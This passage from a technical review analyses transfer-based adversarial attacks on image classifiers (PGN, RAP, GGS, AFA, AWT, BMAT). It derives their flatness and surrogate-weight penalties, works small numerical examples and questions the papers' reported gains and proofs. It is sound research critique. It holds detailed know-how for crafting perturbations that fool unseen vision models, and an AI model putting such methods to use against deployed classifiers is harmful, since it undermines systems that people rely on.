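$$g\Big(x - \alpha \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}\Big) \approx g(x) - \alpha \frac{H g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

Solving this for the Hessian term and putting the result into the previous expression gives:

$$(1 - w)\, g(x) + w\, g\Big(x - \alpha \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}\Big), \qquad w = \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}$$

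A weighted average of the gradient at a point and the gradient a short step towards lower loss approximates the gradient of the penalised loss. Ge and colleagues got the best transfer with equal weights ($w = 0.5$).

When RAP's neighbourhood is small, the lowest loss within $\epsilon_n$ levels per pixel is, to first order, $J - \epsilon_n \lVert g \rVert_1$, so RAP also penalises the length of the gradient, measured by the sum of its absolute values. This approximation is no longer reliable at 16 levels.

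PGN's approximation works almost as well as the exact penalty. Ge and colleagues added the penalty to I-FGSM, once with the exact Hessian term and once with the mix of two gradients that approximates it. From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, the plain attack succeeded 27.8% of the time, compared with 39.2% with the exact term and 37.9% with the mix. Crafting 1,000 examples took 470 seconds with the exact term and 96 with the mix.

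At every iteration, the complete attack draws 20 random neighbours within 48 levels per pixel of the current image, computes the mix at each and adds the average to the momentum. On the same Inception pair, PGN succeeded 90.6% of the time, compared with 84.5% for RAP, 80.7% for EMI-FGSM and 51.0% for MI-FGSM, all older attacks. The differences were larger on an adversarially trained Inception-v3, where PGN succeeded 64.6% of the time, EMI-FGSM 33.0% and MI-FGSM 22.6%.

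### How much of the gain comes from sampling?

PGN samples random neighbours and also looks downhill from each of them. Variance tuning, which *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) introduced, uses random neighbours alone. Its "gradient variance" is the difference between the average gradient of the neighbourhood and the gradient at the image itself:

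$$V_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t + r_i,\, y) - \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)$$

where the $r_i$ are random shifts. At the next iteration, VMI-FGSM adds $V_t$ to the new gradient before updating the momentum. If the gradient at the image has barely changed in the meantime, the sum is close to the neighbourhood's average gradient.

Following the average gradient over a neighbourhood increases the neighbourhood's average loss, which favours broad hills over narrow peaks. In the one-pixel example, the loss averaged over 6 levels on either side is 2.25 at the narrow peak and 3 at the broad hill. Random sampling can therefore lead an attack to a flat region without directed lookahead.

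In their ablations, Ge and colleagues first added the mix of two gradients to older attacks without any random sampling. This raised MI-FGSM's average success rate over six targets from 33.9% to 37.7%. NI-FGSM, which looks towards higher loss, reached 39.4% on the same targets without the mix, so a single look towards higher loss helped slightly more than a single look towards lower loss. Adding the mix to NI-FGSM raised its rate to 43.4%, so the two also worked together.

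They then kept the 20 random neighbours but made the downhill step about 600 times shorter. This makes the two gradients in each mix practically the same, so the attack relies only on sampling.

| Attack crafted on Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.0% | 45.8% | 49.0% |
| PGN, downhill step close to zero | 85.3% | 85.0% | 82.4% |
| PGN, full downhill step | 91.6% | 90.6% | 89.1% |

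Ge and colleagues write that PGN degrades to MI-FGSM as the step shrinks, but the results contradict this. On Inception-v4, sampling accounts for 34 of the 41 points that separate PGN from MI-FGSM, and looking towards lower loss accounts for about 6. Shrinking the step also reduces the number of distinct sample locations from 40 to 20, but this probably explains little of the remaining gain, because going from 12 random neighbours to 20 improved transfer only slightly.

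Even the 6-point difference is not very reliable, because the paper's main results give PGN 81.2% on ResNet-101 under the same stated settings, 8 points below the 89.1% in the ablation. As with NI-FGSM, the $L_1$ normalisation printed in the paper would make the step negligible, so the code presumably uses a longer step.

RAP's directed search can still improve transfer much more than some forms of random averaging. Qin and colleagues compared it with averaging gradients over ten randomly resized and padded copies of the image, which takes about as much computation per iteration. In targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, averaging raised the baseline's success rate from 10.9% to 11.2%, while RAP raised it to 28.3%. This does not contradict the PGN ablation, because resizing an image is a different kind of randomness from adding noise to its pixels.

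### Sampling uphill

In 2025, an attack that samples uphill did better than both RAP and PGN. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, accept that flat regions help transfer, but argue that attacks such as PGN pay for flatness with height. Their own attack, gradient-guided sampling (GGS), computes 20 gradients per iteration at points of the form:

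$$\hat{x}_i = x^{adv}_t + |p_i| \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\tilde{g}_{i-1})$$

Here $p_i$ is random noise of up to 32 levels per pixel and $\tilde{g}_{i-1}$ is the gradient at the previous sample. Each pixel moves a random distance, always in the direction in which the loss was rising at the previous sample. The attack then averages the 20 gradients and updates the momentum as usual.

Niu and colleagues crafted examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on eight targets, including two vision transformers and three adversarially trained networks. In an ablation, they replaced the direction in the formula with a random one, and then with the sum of all earlier gradients from the same sampling round.

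| Attack | Where it computes gradients | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Average of eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | at the image | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| RAP | at a low point nearby | 99.6% | 46.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | at the image, corrected by random neighbours | 99.8% | 48.1% |
| Momentum-guided sampling | uphill, along the sum of earlier gradients | 97.5% | 58.8% |
| Random sampling | at random neighbours | 97.3% | 63.7% |
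| PGN | at random neighbours and downhill from them | 98.6% | 73.8% |
| GGS | uphill, along the previous gradient | 99.3% | 79.9% |

Looking uphill along the accumulated gradients worked worse than sampling at random, while looking along the latest gradient worked much better. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with EMI-FGSM, the previous gradient had also worked better than momentum. Niu and colleagues suggest that the accumulated sum changes slowly, so the later samples all lie in much the same direction and their gradients are nearly identical. The latest gradient varies more, so the samples spread over more directions.

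PGN's 10-point lead over random sampling suggests that looking downhill helps too, although PGN also samples from a wider neighbourhood than GGS and computes twice as many gradients. When Niu and colleagues used their uphill samples inside PGN, the average over all nine models, including the surrogate, rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. GGS alone had reached 82.1%, so adding PGN's downhill step to GGS gained only about one point.

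GGS's results are hard to reconcile with the theory behind PGN. Reversing the sign in the derivation shows that, to first order, a gradient computed uphill is the gradient of the loss *plus* a multiple of the gradient's length. GGS should therefore favour regions where the loss is steep. Yet Niu and colleagues' plots show its examples in regions that are flat and have higher loss than PGN's. The most likely reason is that the samples lie 16 levels away on average, too far for a first-order approximation, and that the random distances smooth the loss much as EMI-FGSM does. Flipping only the sign in the GGS formula would test the effect of direction more cleanly than comparing GGS with PGN.

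The claim that finding flatter regions means settling for lower loss has better support. On the surrogate, ResNet-50, PGN's targeted attacks succeeded only 49.5% of the time, compared with 98.1% for MI-FGSM and 90.7% for GGS, so PGN had fewer successful examples to transfer.

### "Deceptive flatness"

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, defend the search for flat ground but think that RAP and PGN often settle on the wrong kind. They distinguish two measures over a neighbourhood of radius $\xi$ around the adversarial example:

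$$\Psi_0 = \max_{x'} \big( J(x^{adv}) - J(x') \big), \qquad \Psi_1 = \xi \cdot \max_{x'} \lVert \nabla J(x') \rVert_2$$

The first is the largest drop in loss within the neighbourhood, which RAP keeps small. The second is the largest gradient norm there, multiplied by the neighbourhood's radius, and PGN keeps the gradient norms small. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attack that relies on gradients can stop on a small plateau with sharp edges, which they call deceptive flatness, and an attack that relies on the drop can get stuck if it searches too small a region.

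A small $\Psi_1$ also limits $\Psi_0$, up to a factor that depends on how distance is measured, because the loss cannot fall sharply between two points if every gradient between them is small. If PGN stops on a deceptive plateau, either the sharp edge lies outside the neighbourhood or the 20 random samples missed it. More or better-placed samples could detect a missed edge without a new definition of flatness.

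Their adversarial flatness attack (AFA) penalises both measures. It computes four gradients per sample: $g_0$ at the sample, $g_1$ downhill from it, $g_2$ at a further shifted point and $g_3$ downhill from that one. The penalised direction is:

$$g_0 + \lambda \big( \beta (g_1 - g_0) + (1 - \beta)(g_3 - g_2) \big)$$

Zhang and colleagues report that this direction began to oppose the ascent direction after the seventh iteration. To prevent that, they added $g_1 + g_2 + g_3$, which improved transfer considerably.

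The printed settings give $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = \alpha\beta$, which is about 0.003 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the paper's limit of 16/255 implies. The four gradients then have weights between 0.998 and 1.002, so AFA almost just adds up four neighbouring gradients, and its flatness penalty has almost no influence. These settings also make the reported reversal hard to understand, because the original direction would have been almost exactly $g_0$. Perhaps the experiments used a larger $\lambda$. If not, the attack's success is further evidence for averaging.

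AFA also shifts each random sample by 2.4 levels according to a running total of earlier gradients. The paper says this steers sampling away from regions the attack has already explored, but the two minus signs in the printed formula cancel, so the shift is towards higher loss. Neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS), from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), has a similar purpose. Zhang and colleagues say it uses gradients from the previous two rounds of sampling to keep new samples from repeating earlier ones.

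AFA had the highest success rate throughout Zhang and colleagues' experiments. It succeeded 95.2% of the time when transferring from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, compared with 90.5% for PGN, 82.5% for NCS and 80.6% for RAP. Its lead over PGN shrank to one percentage point (48.7% against 47.7%) when transferring from ResNet-50 to the vision transformer ViT-B/16, although AFA computes twice as many gradients per sample. Niu and colleagues compared NCS with GGS over ten runs, averaging success rates over six models including the surrogate. GGS did better with ResNet-50 as the surrogate (85.1% against 76.4%) and with ViT-B, while NCS did better by less than a percentage point with Inception-v3.

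RAP's reported success rates vary widely between papers. For transfer from Inception-v3 to an adversarially trained Inception-v3, Ge and colleagues measured 56.9%, Niu and colleagues 44.1% and Zhang and colleagues 17.0%, all with 400 iterations. PGN's success rates in the same three papers were between 64.4% and 65.9%. A large improvement over RAP is therefore weaker evidence for a method than a small improvement over PGN.

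### Does flatness cause transfer?

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* proves that, in terms of the loss $J$, the target's average loss near the adversarial example is at least the surrogate's loss, minus the flatness penalty, minus the largest discrepancy between the two models' losses in that neighbourhood. A smaller penalty raises this lower bound. But the attacker cannot measure the discrepancy, and if it is large, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The theorem makes precise an assumption behind the one-pixel example, that flatness on the surrogate is useful if the target's loss is similar. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks are similar enough.

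The experiments mostly show that attacks designed to find flat regions of the loss surface transfer well. Ge and colleagues added their penalty to I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, saw average gains of 5.3 and 7.2 points, and took these as strong validation of the link between flatness and transfer. However, the attacks with the penalty also computed gradients at a random neighbour, which could raise transfer by itself. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the link still lacks a theoretical explanation. *Maximin Expected Flatness* claims only that the success of RAP and PGN reveals a "positive correlation" between flatness and transfer.

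The plots of flat hilltops in these papers are also weak evidence. They typically show the loss along one or two random directions from the finished example. With 268,203 pixel values, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the plot can look level even where the loss falls steeply in the direction that RAP and PGN are meant to control. Ge and colleagues plotted seven images, and chose three of them because only PGN's version had transferred. Niu and colleagues averaged over 32 examples and also plotted the loss on other models, which is more informative. In their plots, PGN's examples are flatter but have lower loss, and they transfer less well than GGS's, so the flattest example is not necessarily the most transferable.

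To show that flatness itself causes transfer, an experiment would have to compare examples that differ only in flatness, with the same loss on the surrogate and the same number of random samples used to craft them. None of the comparisons between RAP, PGN, GGS and AFA does this, because each attack changes the surrogate loss, the sampling and the direction of the lookahead together. So far, the evidence shows that flatness correlates with transfer, and in the ablations more of the improvement comes from averaging over a wide neighbourhood than from looking towards lower loss.

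## What happens if the surrogate takes a hypothetical training step?

A model step changes the surrogate's weights, whereas a lookahead point shifts only the image. Before each attack step, the attacker briefly trains the surrogate on the current adversarial image with the correct label, then uses the input gradient at the updated weights to move the image.

An adversarial image may fool the surrogate only because a few weights happen to have particular values. A small change to those weights would then restore the right answer, and another network probably doesn't share the error. If the surrogate still misclassifies the image after a training step meant to correct this error, the error depends less on particular weights and should have a better chance of transferring.

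Write $J(x, \theta)$ for the loss on image $x$ of a surrogate with weights $\theta$, leaving out the true class because it stays the same. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives new weights:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta J(x, \theta)$$

If $\eta$ is small, a Taylor expansion gives the loss on the new weights:

$$J(x, \theta') \approx J(x, \theta) - \eta \lVert \nabla_\theta J(x, \theta) \rVert_2^2$$

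The last term is how much the training step reduces the loss. An attack that maximises $J(x, \theta')$ therefore favours images with a high loss and a small weight gradient, whose errors the surrogate cannot quickly unlearn. PGN similarly penalises the norm of the input gradient. The objective also resembles a version of RAP applied to the weights, because the lowest loss among all weights within a distance $\rho$ of $\theta$ is, to first order, $J - \rho \lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert_2$.

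This argument applies only to models whose weights are close to the surrogate's. Two networks from separate training runs usually have very different weights, and a vision transformer has no weights that correspond to those of a ResNet. Experiments are needed to determine whether resistance to a small training step helps against such targets.

### One step by hand

Take a logistic classifier with two inputs and two weights. It gives the true class the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot x})$, and its loss is $-\log p$. The two gradients are:

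$$\nabla_x J = -(1-p)\,w, \qquad \nabla_w J = -(1-p)\,x$$

Let the weights be $(1, -0.2)$ and the image $(0.4, 2)$. Then $w \cdot x = 0$, so $p = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.693. The input gradient is $(-0.5, 0.1)$, so a plain attack lowers the first input and raises the second.

The weight gradient is $(-0.2, -1)$. A training step with $\eta = 0.3$ changes the weights to $(1.06, 0.1)$, so the second weight is now positive. The step lowers the loss to 0.429. The Taylor expansion predicts 0.381, which is only a rough estimate for a step this large. At the new weights, the input gradient is $(-0.370, -0.035)$, so the attack lowers both inputs.

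Suppose each attack moves both inputs by 0.1. The table gives the resulting image's loss on the original weights and after the classifier takes one training step on that image.

| Attack | New image | Loss on original weights | Loss after a training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0.3, 2.1) | 0.755 | 0.439 |
| With model step | (0.3, 1.9) | 0.734 | 0.475 |

The plain attack reaches a higher loss on the original weights, but the training step removes more of that loss. The classifier's weight gradient is proportional to the input, so the step changes the weight on a large input the most. Raising the second input therefore increases the loss on the original weights, but also increases how much of it the step removes.

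The example also shows a weakness in the idea. The squared length of the weight gradient here is $(1-p)^2 \lVert x \rVert^2$. Once the classifier is confidently wrong, $1-p$ is close to 1, and the attack can reduce the penalty only by shrinking the inputs. The same is true of the last layer of a deep network, with the features from the layer below in place of the inputs. An error can therefore be hard to unlearn just because the features are small, and there is no obvious reason for other networks to share such an error.

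### Half of the penalty goes missing

In practice the attacker computes $\theta'$ and then treats it as a constant while computing the input gradient. But $\theta'$ depends on the image, because a different image would have produced a different training step. Let $M$ be the matrix of mixed second derivatives, whose entry $M_{ij}$ is the rate at which the gradient at pixel $i$ changes with weight $j$. With constant $\theta'$, the input gradient is approximately:

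$$\nabla_x J(x, \theta) - \eta\, M \nabla_\theta J(x, \theta)$$

Differentiating the penalised loss itself gives:

$$\nabla_x J(x, \theta) - 2\eta\, M \nabla_\theta J(x, \theta)$$

The factor of 2 comes from the product rule. The penalty is the weight gradient multiplied by itself, and both factors change with the image. Treating the new weights as constant keeps only one of the two resulting terms.

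In the example with $\eta = 0.15$, the training step changes the second weight from $-0.2$ to $-0.05$. Because the weight is still negative, an attack that treats the weights as constant raises the second input, whereas an attack that uses the full derivative lowers it. Doubling $\eta$ to 0.3 makes the weight positive, so both attacks lower the input.

The same factor appears in meta-learning, which trains a model so that a few gradient steps will adapt it to a new task. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) expands the update of the meta-learning method MAML and finds a second-order term with coefficient $2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate of the adaptation steps. The coefficient is only $\alpha$ in a version that takes less compute because it ignores how the adapted weights depend on the original ones. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees*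 (2024) calls the resulting bias irreducible. The bias matters in meta-learning because the trained model will later take adaptation steps of a given size. An attacker has no later use for the adapted surrogate, so they can double $\eta$ to recover the missing term to first order.

### Earlier attacks with a temporary step

In data poisoning, the training step is real. The attacker makes small changes to training images and leaves their labels correct, aiming to make a model trained on them misclassify one particular image. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping et al., 2020) treats this as a two-level problem, in which the victim minimises its training loss and the attacker chooses the training images to cause the misclassification after training. It approximates this problem with methods from meta-learning. The attack works even when the victim trains from scratch, with random initial weights that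 the attacker does not know.

Here the attacker cannot treat the trained weights as constant, because the poisoned images affect the victim's prediction on the chosen image only through those weights. If the weights were constant, the gradient would be zero. Differentiating through training takes a lot of compute. According to *Witches' Brew* (2020), the attack simulates two training steps on each of 24 models and needs the equivalent of $3 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 8{,}640$ epochs of normal training, in addition to training the 24 models.

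The shortcut works in a transfer attack because the adversarial image enters the loss directly. The target model never trains on that image, so the surrogate's hypothetical step does not predict a real update to the target. The step acts only as a penalty, and the attacker has to find its best size by trial and error.

Two transfer attacks from 2021 borrowed from meta-learning but moved the image rather than the weights. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, started from ten models. At each iteration their attack draws six of them at random and takes five uphill steps against an ensemble of the first five. It then computes the gradient of the sixth at the temporary image and applies it to the real one. The sixth model stands in for an unseen target. If $g_A$ is the ensemble's input gradient and $g_B$ the sixth model's, a single temporary step of length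 $\alpha$ gives:

$$J_B(x + \alpha g_A) \approx J_B(x) + \alpha\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

The attack therefore favours images where the sixth model's gradient agrees with that of the other five. Yuan and colleagues describe the product of these gradients as a cosine similarity, but it also grows with the length of either gradient, so the attack favours large gradients as well as agreement. Like the attack with constant weights, it does not differentiate through the temporary step and so loses part of the alignment term.

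The gains were largest for targeted attacks. When Yuan and colleagues added their method to an attack that randomly resizes the image, the average success rate on five unseen target models rose from 19.4% to 47.9%. Both versions had access to all ten surrogate models, so this is weak evidence of how much the method would help an attacker with only one.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*, tried to get the necessary variety from one surrogate. Their attack (LLTA) resizes the image at random and scales the gradient that flows backward through each residual layer by a partly random factor. This scaling does not change the surrogate's predictions. LLTA averages the gradient over some of these variants, takes a temporary step of the full 16 levels, and computes gradients at the new point on other variants. It then adds the gradients from both points and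 takes an ordinary step from the real image.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LLTA succeeded 86.7% of the time on average against eleven normally trained targets and 46.2% against four adversarially trained ones. These rates fell to 74.4% and 28.6% without meta-learning, and to 58.0% and 28.5% without the changes to the backward pass. Fang and colleagues do not report how many gradients the attack still averaged without meta-learning, so averaging fewer gradients may explain some of the first drop.

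### Adversarial weight tuning

Chen and colleagues let the weights themselves move. Their attack, adversarial weight tuning (AWT), updates the surrogate at every iteration on the sum of two losses, one for the current adversarial image and one for the clean image:

$$J_{AWT}(\theta) = J(x^{adv}_t, \theta) + J(x, \theta)$$

The clean image is there to keep the surrogate from forgetting how to classify it. The update has an upward part and a downward part:

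$$\hat\theta = \theta + \beta \nabla J_{AWT}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - r \nabla J_{AWT}(\hat\theta)$$

with $\beta = 0.005$ and $r = 0.002$. The attack first moves to weights with a higher loss, computes the weight gradient there, and uses it to lower the loss from the original weights.

This procedure is a form of sharpness-aware minimisation, which Foret and colleagues proposed in 2020 as a way to train models that generalise better. A Taylor expansion shows what the detour adds:

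$$\nabla J(\theta + \beta \nabla J) \approx \nabla \Big( J + \tfrac{\beta}{2} \lVert \nabla J \rVert_2^2 \Big)$$

The downward step therefore reduces both the loss and the length of the weight gradient. With $\beta = 0.005$, the upward step doubles the downward gradient only in directions where the loss has a curvature of about 200, and has less effect in other directions. Chen and colleagues did not test AWT without the upward step, so it is unclear whether sharpness-aware training works better here than an ordinary training step.

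After updating the weights, AWT runs one iteration of PGN on the new surrogate. It restores the original weights only after the whole attack, so by the last of the ten iterations the surrogate has trained on ten successive versions of the image. That changes the penalty. If $h_s$ is the weight gradient that the surrogate followed at iteration $s$, the loss on the tuned weights is approximately:

$$J(x, \theta) - r \sum_s \nabla_\theta J(x, \theta) \cdot h_s$$

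The attack now does worse when it repeats errors that the surrogate has begun to unlearn, and better when it finds new ones. Treating the weights as constant also introduces less error than in a one-step version, because the earlier updates do not depend on the current image and only the newest term in the sum is incomplete.

| Surrogate | Target | MI-FGSM | PGN | NCS | AWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
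| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 11.7% | 49.2% | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v4 | 26.7% | 73.2% | 67.8% | 77.0% |
| ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | 18.5% | 63.0% | 58.5% | 68.0% |
| ResNet-101 | Inception-v4 | 36.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% | 82.4% |
| Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | 13.4% | 31.7% | 38.2% | 39.2% |
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-101 | 22.6% | 47.3% | 56.8% | 55.3% |

AWT and PGN use the same number of neighbours and the same nominal radius, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the model step. From ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16, AWT beats MI-FGSM by 47.3 points. PGN accounts for 37.5 of those points, and the model step adds the other 9.8. Averaged over nine transformers, the model step adds 8.8 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 4.6 with ResNet-101.

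Elsewhere the gain is small or doubtful. From ResNet-101 to Inception-v4, it is 0.3 points, which is less than the discrepancies within the paper. The appendix gives AWT 83.0% on that pair instead of 82.4%, and 78.0% instead of 77.0% from ResNet-50, while the baseline values are unchanged. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, AWT clearly beats PGN, but it leads NCS by an average of only 0.7 points on the nine transformers, and NCS does better on ResNet-101. The claim that AWT consistently outperforms every other attack therefore doesn't hold for this surrogate.

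Chen and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 surrogate to test the weight updates without PGN, adding them to four attacks that transform the image. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image. TIM smooths the gradient to imitate shifted copies of the image. SIM, the scale-invariant attack, averages gradients over copies with scaled-down pixel values, and Admix also blends in parts of other images.

| Base attack | Inception-v4, alone | Inception-v4, with AWT | ViT-B/16, alone | ViT-B/16, with AWT |
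|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 43.3% | 48.5% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| TIM | 31.5% | 39.4% | 18.0% | 21.2% |
| Admix | 49.7% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 32.6% |
| SIM | 39.3% | 58.2% | 18.6% | 31.6% |

The model step helps all four attacks, which is good evidence that its benefit does not depend on PGN. The last two rows suggest that this benefit overlaps with that of other attacks, although Chen and colleagues write that the step complements them without any overlap. On ViT-B/16, Admix alone is 8.4 points ahead of SIM, but with AWT the lead shrinks to one point, so training the surrogate seems to provide much of the same benefit as blending in other images.

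The ResNet-50 in these experiments is also unusually hard to fool. Even with full access to it, MI-FGSM succeeds only 79.9% of the time, whereas Niu and colleagues measured 99.8% for the same attack and architecture. An attack that fails to fool its own surrogate on a fifth of the images can improve its transfer success rate just by fooling the surrogate more often. PGN and AWT fool the surrogate at similar rates (95.3% and 96.4%), so this hardly affects the comparison between them. Fooling the surrogate more often could explain part of the 18.9 points that SIM gains on Inception-v4, but Chen and colleagues do not report how often the combined attacks did so.

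### Can a change of weights stand in for a change of image?

Chen and colleagues justify AWT with two propositions that connect the surrogate's weights to its input. The first is meant to show that shifting the image can make up for the difference between a surrogate and a target of the same architecture. It considers a weight change $u$ whose size tends to zero, and asserts that for every image $x$ there is a shift $\delta$ with

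$$\lVert f_{\theta+u}(x) - f_\theta(x+\delta) \rVert \le \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ also tends to zero. But $\delta = 0$ already satisfies this. A network's output changes continuously with its weights, so a vanishing change of weights causes a vanishing change of output, and there is nothing left for the shift to make up. The proof actually does better without it. It bounds the effect of the weight change by some small number, picks a shift whose own effect is no larger, and ends up with a bound twice as large as it had before adding the shift.

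A more useful statement would show that a suitable shift in the input cancels the effect of a weight change of a fixed size. This is plausible for one image, since a 224 by 224 image has 150,528 adjustable pixel values and the classifier has only 1,000 outputs to match. However, matching the outputs at one point does not match the gradients there, and the attack depends on the gradients. A small weight change also cannot turn a ResNet into a transformer, yet AWT's largest gains with ResNet-50 as the surrogate are on transformers.

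The second proposition is that images with a long input gradient also tend to have a long weight gradient. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the two lengths in real networks. They use this result to argue that flatness in the weights and flatness in the image occur together.

The logistic classifier suggests that the two gradient lengths may be correlated simply because both depend on the loss. Its input gradient has length $(1-p)\lVert w \rVert$ and its weight gradient has length $(1-p)\lVert x \rVert$. The shared factor $1-p$ measures how wrong the classifier is, so both gradients are short for images it classifies confidently and correctly. That alone would produce a strong correlation across a varied set of images. But at a fixed loss, the input gradient's length is fixed while the weight gradient's length still varies with $\lVert x \rVert$, so an attack could shorten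 the weight gradient without changing the length of the input gradient. A correlation among images with similar losses would be better evidence of a link beyond the shared factor.

Chen and colleagues also tested directly whether examples that tolerate changes to the weights transfer better. They added random noise to the surrogate's weights and measured how much its output on each adversarial example changed. Across 100 examples, a larger change tended to mean a weaker effect on VGG-16 (correlation $-0.64$). Of the nine attacks they compared, AWT produced the most stable examples.

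The measure is much worse at ranking attacks. At the smallest noise level on ResNet-50, PGN's examples changed by 0.224 and MI-FGSM's by 0.193, which would make MI-FGSM the more transferable attack. But PGN succeeds more than four times as often on ViT-B/16. Chen and colleagues attribute this to using only ten noise samples. Alternatively, tolerance to small weight changes may explain only a small part of transfer between different architectures.

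### BMAT and the learned starting point

*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) presents BMAT, a two-phase attack that combines the model step with a learned starting perturbation.

The first phase starts from a trial perturbation and takes several joint steps. In each step, one backward pass computes both the input gradient, which moves the image towards higher loss, and the weight gradient, which moves the surrogate towards lower loss on the adversarial and clean images. Because both gradients come from the same pass, each image step uses weights that have adapted to the earlier images but not to the current one, whereas AWT trains on the current image first. After the joint steps, this attack measures how well the resulting image fools a second model, the "pseudo-surrogate", and adjusts the trial perturbation to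 fool it better. It then restores the surrogate's original weights and starts again.

In the second phase, an ordinary iterative attack starts from the learned perturbation instead of the clean image. The default version runs this phase on the original weights, so the model step influences the final example only through the attack's starting point.

As printed, BMAT's formula for learning the starting point would never change the starting perturbation. The formula uses the implicit function theorem, which describes how the solution of an optimisation problem moves when the problem changes, to calculate how a change of starting point would affect the result. But the starting point does not appear in the loss that the joint steps optimise, so the mixed derivative in the formula is zero. Liu, Guo and Gao note that they mean the result of a finite number of steps, not an exact optimum. That result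 does depend on the starting point, but the theorem does not describe how. Since the reported starting perturbations do change, the code presumably adds the starting perturbation to the loss in some way.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Liu and colleagues added BMAT to 24 combinations of older attacks and report an average relative gain of 23.3%. For the plain iterative attack, average success over the ten targets rose from 13.4% to 18.4%, and success on the vision transformer ViT from 4.2% to 5.8%. The plain attack averaged only 13.7% when run for 40 iterations, while a version of BMAT with 40 steps over both phases, not counting the extra work of adjusting the starting point, averaged 18.6%.

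These gains are not limited to a single surrogate. The main experiments use Inception-v3 as the pseudo-surrogate, but two of the ten targets are adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3, and two more are Inception-ResNets. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested BMAT with randomly perturbed copies of ResNet-50 as the pseudo-surrogate. The average success rate for the plain attack was then 18.9%, slightly higher than with Inception-v3, but the gain was distributed very differently across the targets. Success on MobileNet rose from 36.6% to 63.2%, nearly half of the total improvement across the ten targets, while success on ViT barely changed, at 4.3%.

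Another experiment compares the default version with one that keeps taking model steps in the second phase. The baseline here combines momentum with random resizing.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Four CNNs | Three adversarially trained CNNs | Three transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.0% | 29.6% | 27.6% |
| BMAT, ResNet-50 only | 66.8% | 38.0% | 28.1% |
| BMAT, ResNet-50 only, model steps throughout | 68.6% | 42.0% | 30.7% |
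| BMAT with Inception-v3 | 65.7% | 44.5% | 32.4% |

Continuing the model steps gains 1.9 points on the normally trained convolutional networks (CNNs), 4.0 on the adversarially trained CNNs and 2.5 on the transformers. Adding Inception-v3 instead gains more on the adversarially trained CNNs and the transformers, but loses a point on the normally trained CNNs. With neither change, BMAT barely improves on the baseline against transformers.

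Liu and colleagues also separated the two parts of BMAT in attacks on semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The surrogate was DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Attack | UPerNet (CNN) | PSPNet-R101 (CNN) | Segformer (transformer) | SETR (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
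| MI-FGSM | 4.29 | 6.52 | 32.99 | 43.38 |
| With learned start | 1.56 | 3.11 | 29.78 | 44.42 |
| With learned start and model step | 1.96 | 3.57 | 28.53 | 42.61 |

The learned start accounts for most of the improvement, except on SETR, where it weakens the attack. Adding the model step improves the attack on both transformers by one to two points and slightly weakens it on the CNNs. The pattern is the same with another CNN as the surrogate. Liu and colleagues conclude that adapting the surrogate mainly helps transfer between architectures. AWT's larger gains on transformers fit this conclusion, but the classification results above fit it less well, because there the model step helped on CNNs too. None of these runs uses the model step without the learned start.

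It is also possible that any change to the weights would help, whether or not it lowers the loss. In the PGN ablation, random shifts of the image accounted for most of the improvement. Older work has also used random changes to the surrogate. *RaPA* (2025) describes Ghost Networks, an earlier attack that perturbs the surrogate to create a set of variants and picks one at each iteration. Comparing the model step with a random weight change of the same length would test this possibility, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report that control.

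In the closest test, Liu and colleagues added BMAT to MBA, an attack that samples many versions of the surrogate's weights. Continuing the model steps in the second phase raised average success from 46.8% to 48.7%, a gain of 1.9 points, compared with 2.7 points without MBA. A directed step therefore still helps a little when the attack already varies the weights at random.

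## How large should the step be, and must every step stay within the limit?

With the conventional step of $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, clipping to the limit at every iteration has no effect, because the $T$ steps cannot add up to more than $\epsilon$. This step size also makes the limit hard to reach, because a pixel gets there only if its gradient has the same sign in all $T$ iterations. Each step in the opposite direction leaves it another $2\alpha$ short.

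With a larger step, the attacker has to decide when to clip. Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Virtual Step and Auxiliary Gradients*, clip only once, after the last iteration. They call the larger step "virtual" because it no longer corresponds to the size of the final perturbation. They combine it with auxiliary gradients, which are loss gradients for randomly chosen wrong classes, and call the combined attack VA-I-FGSM.

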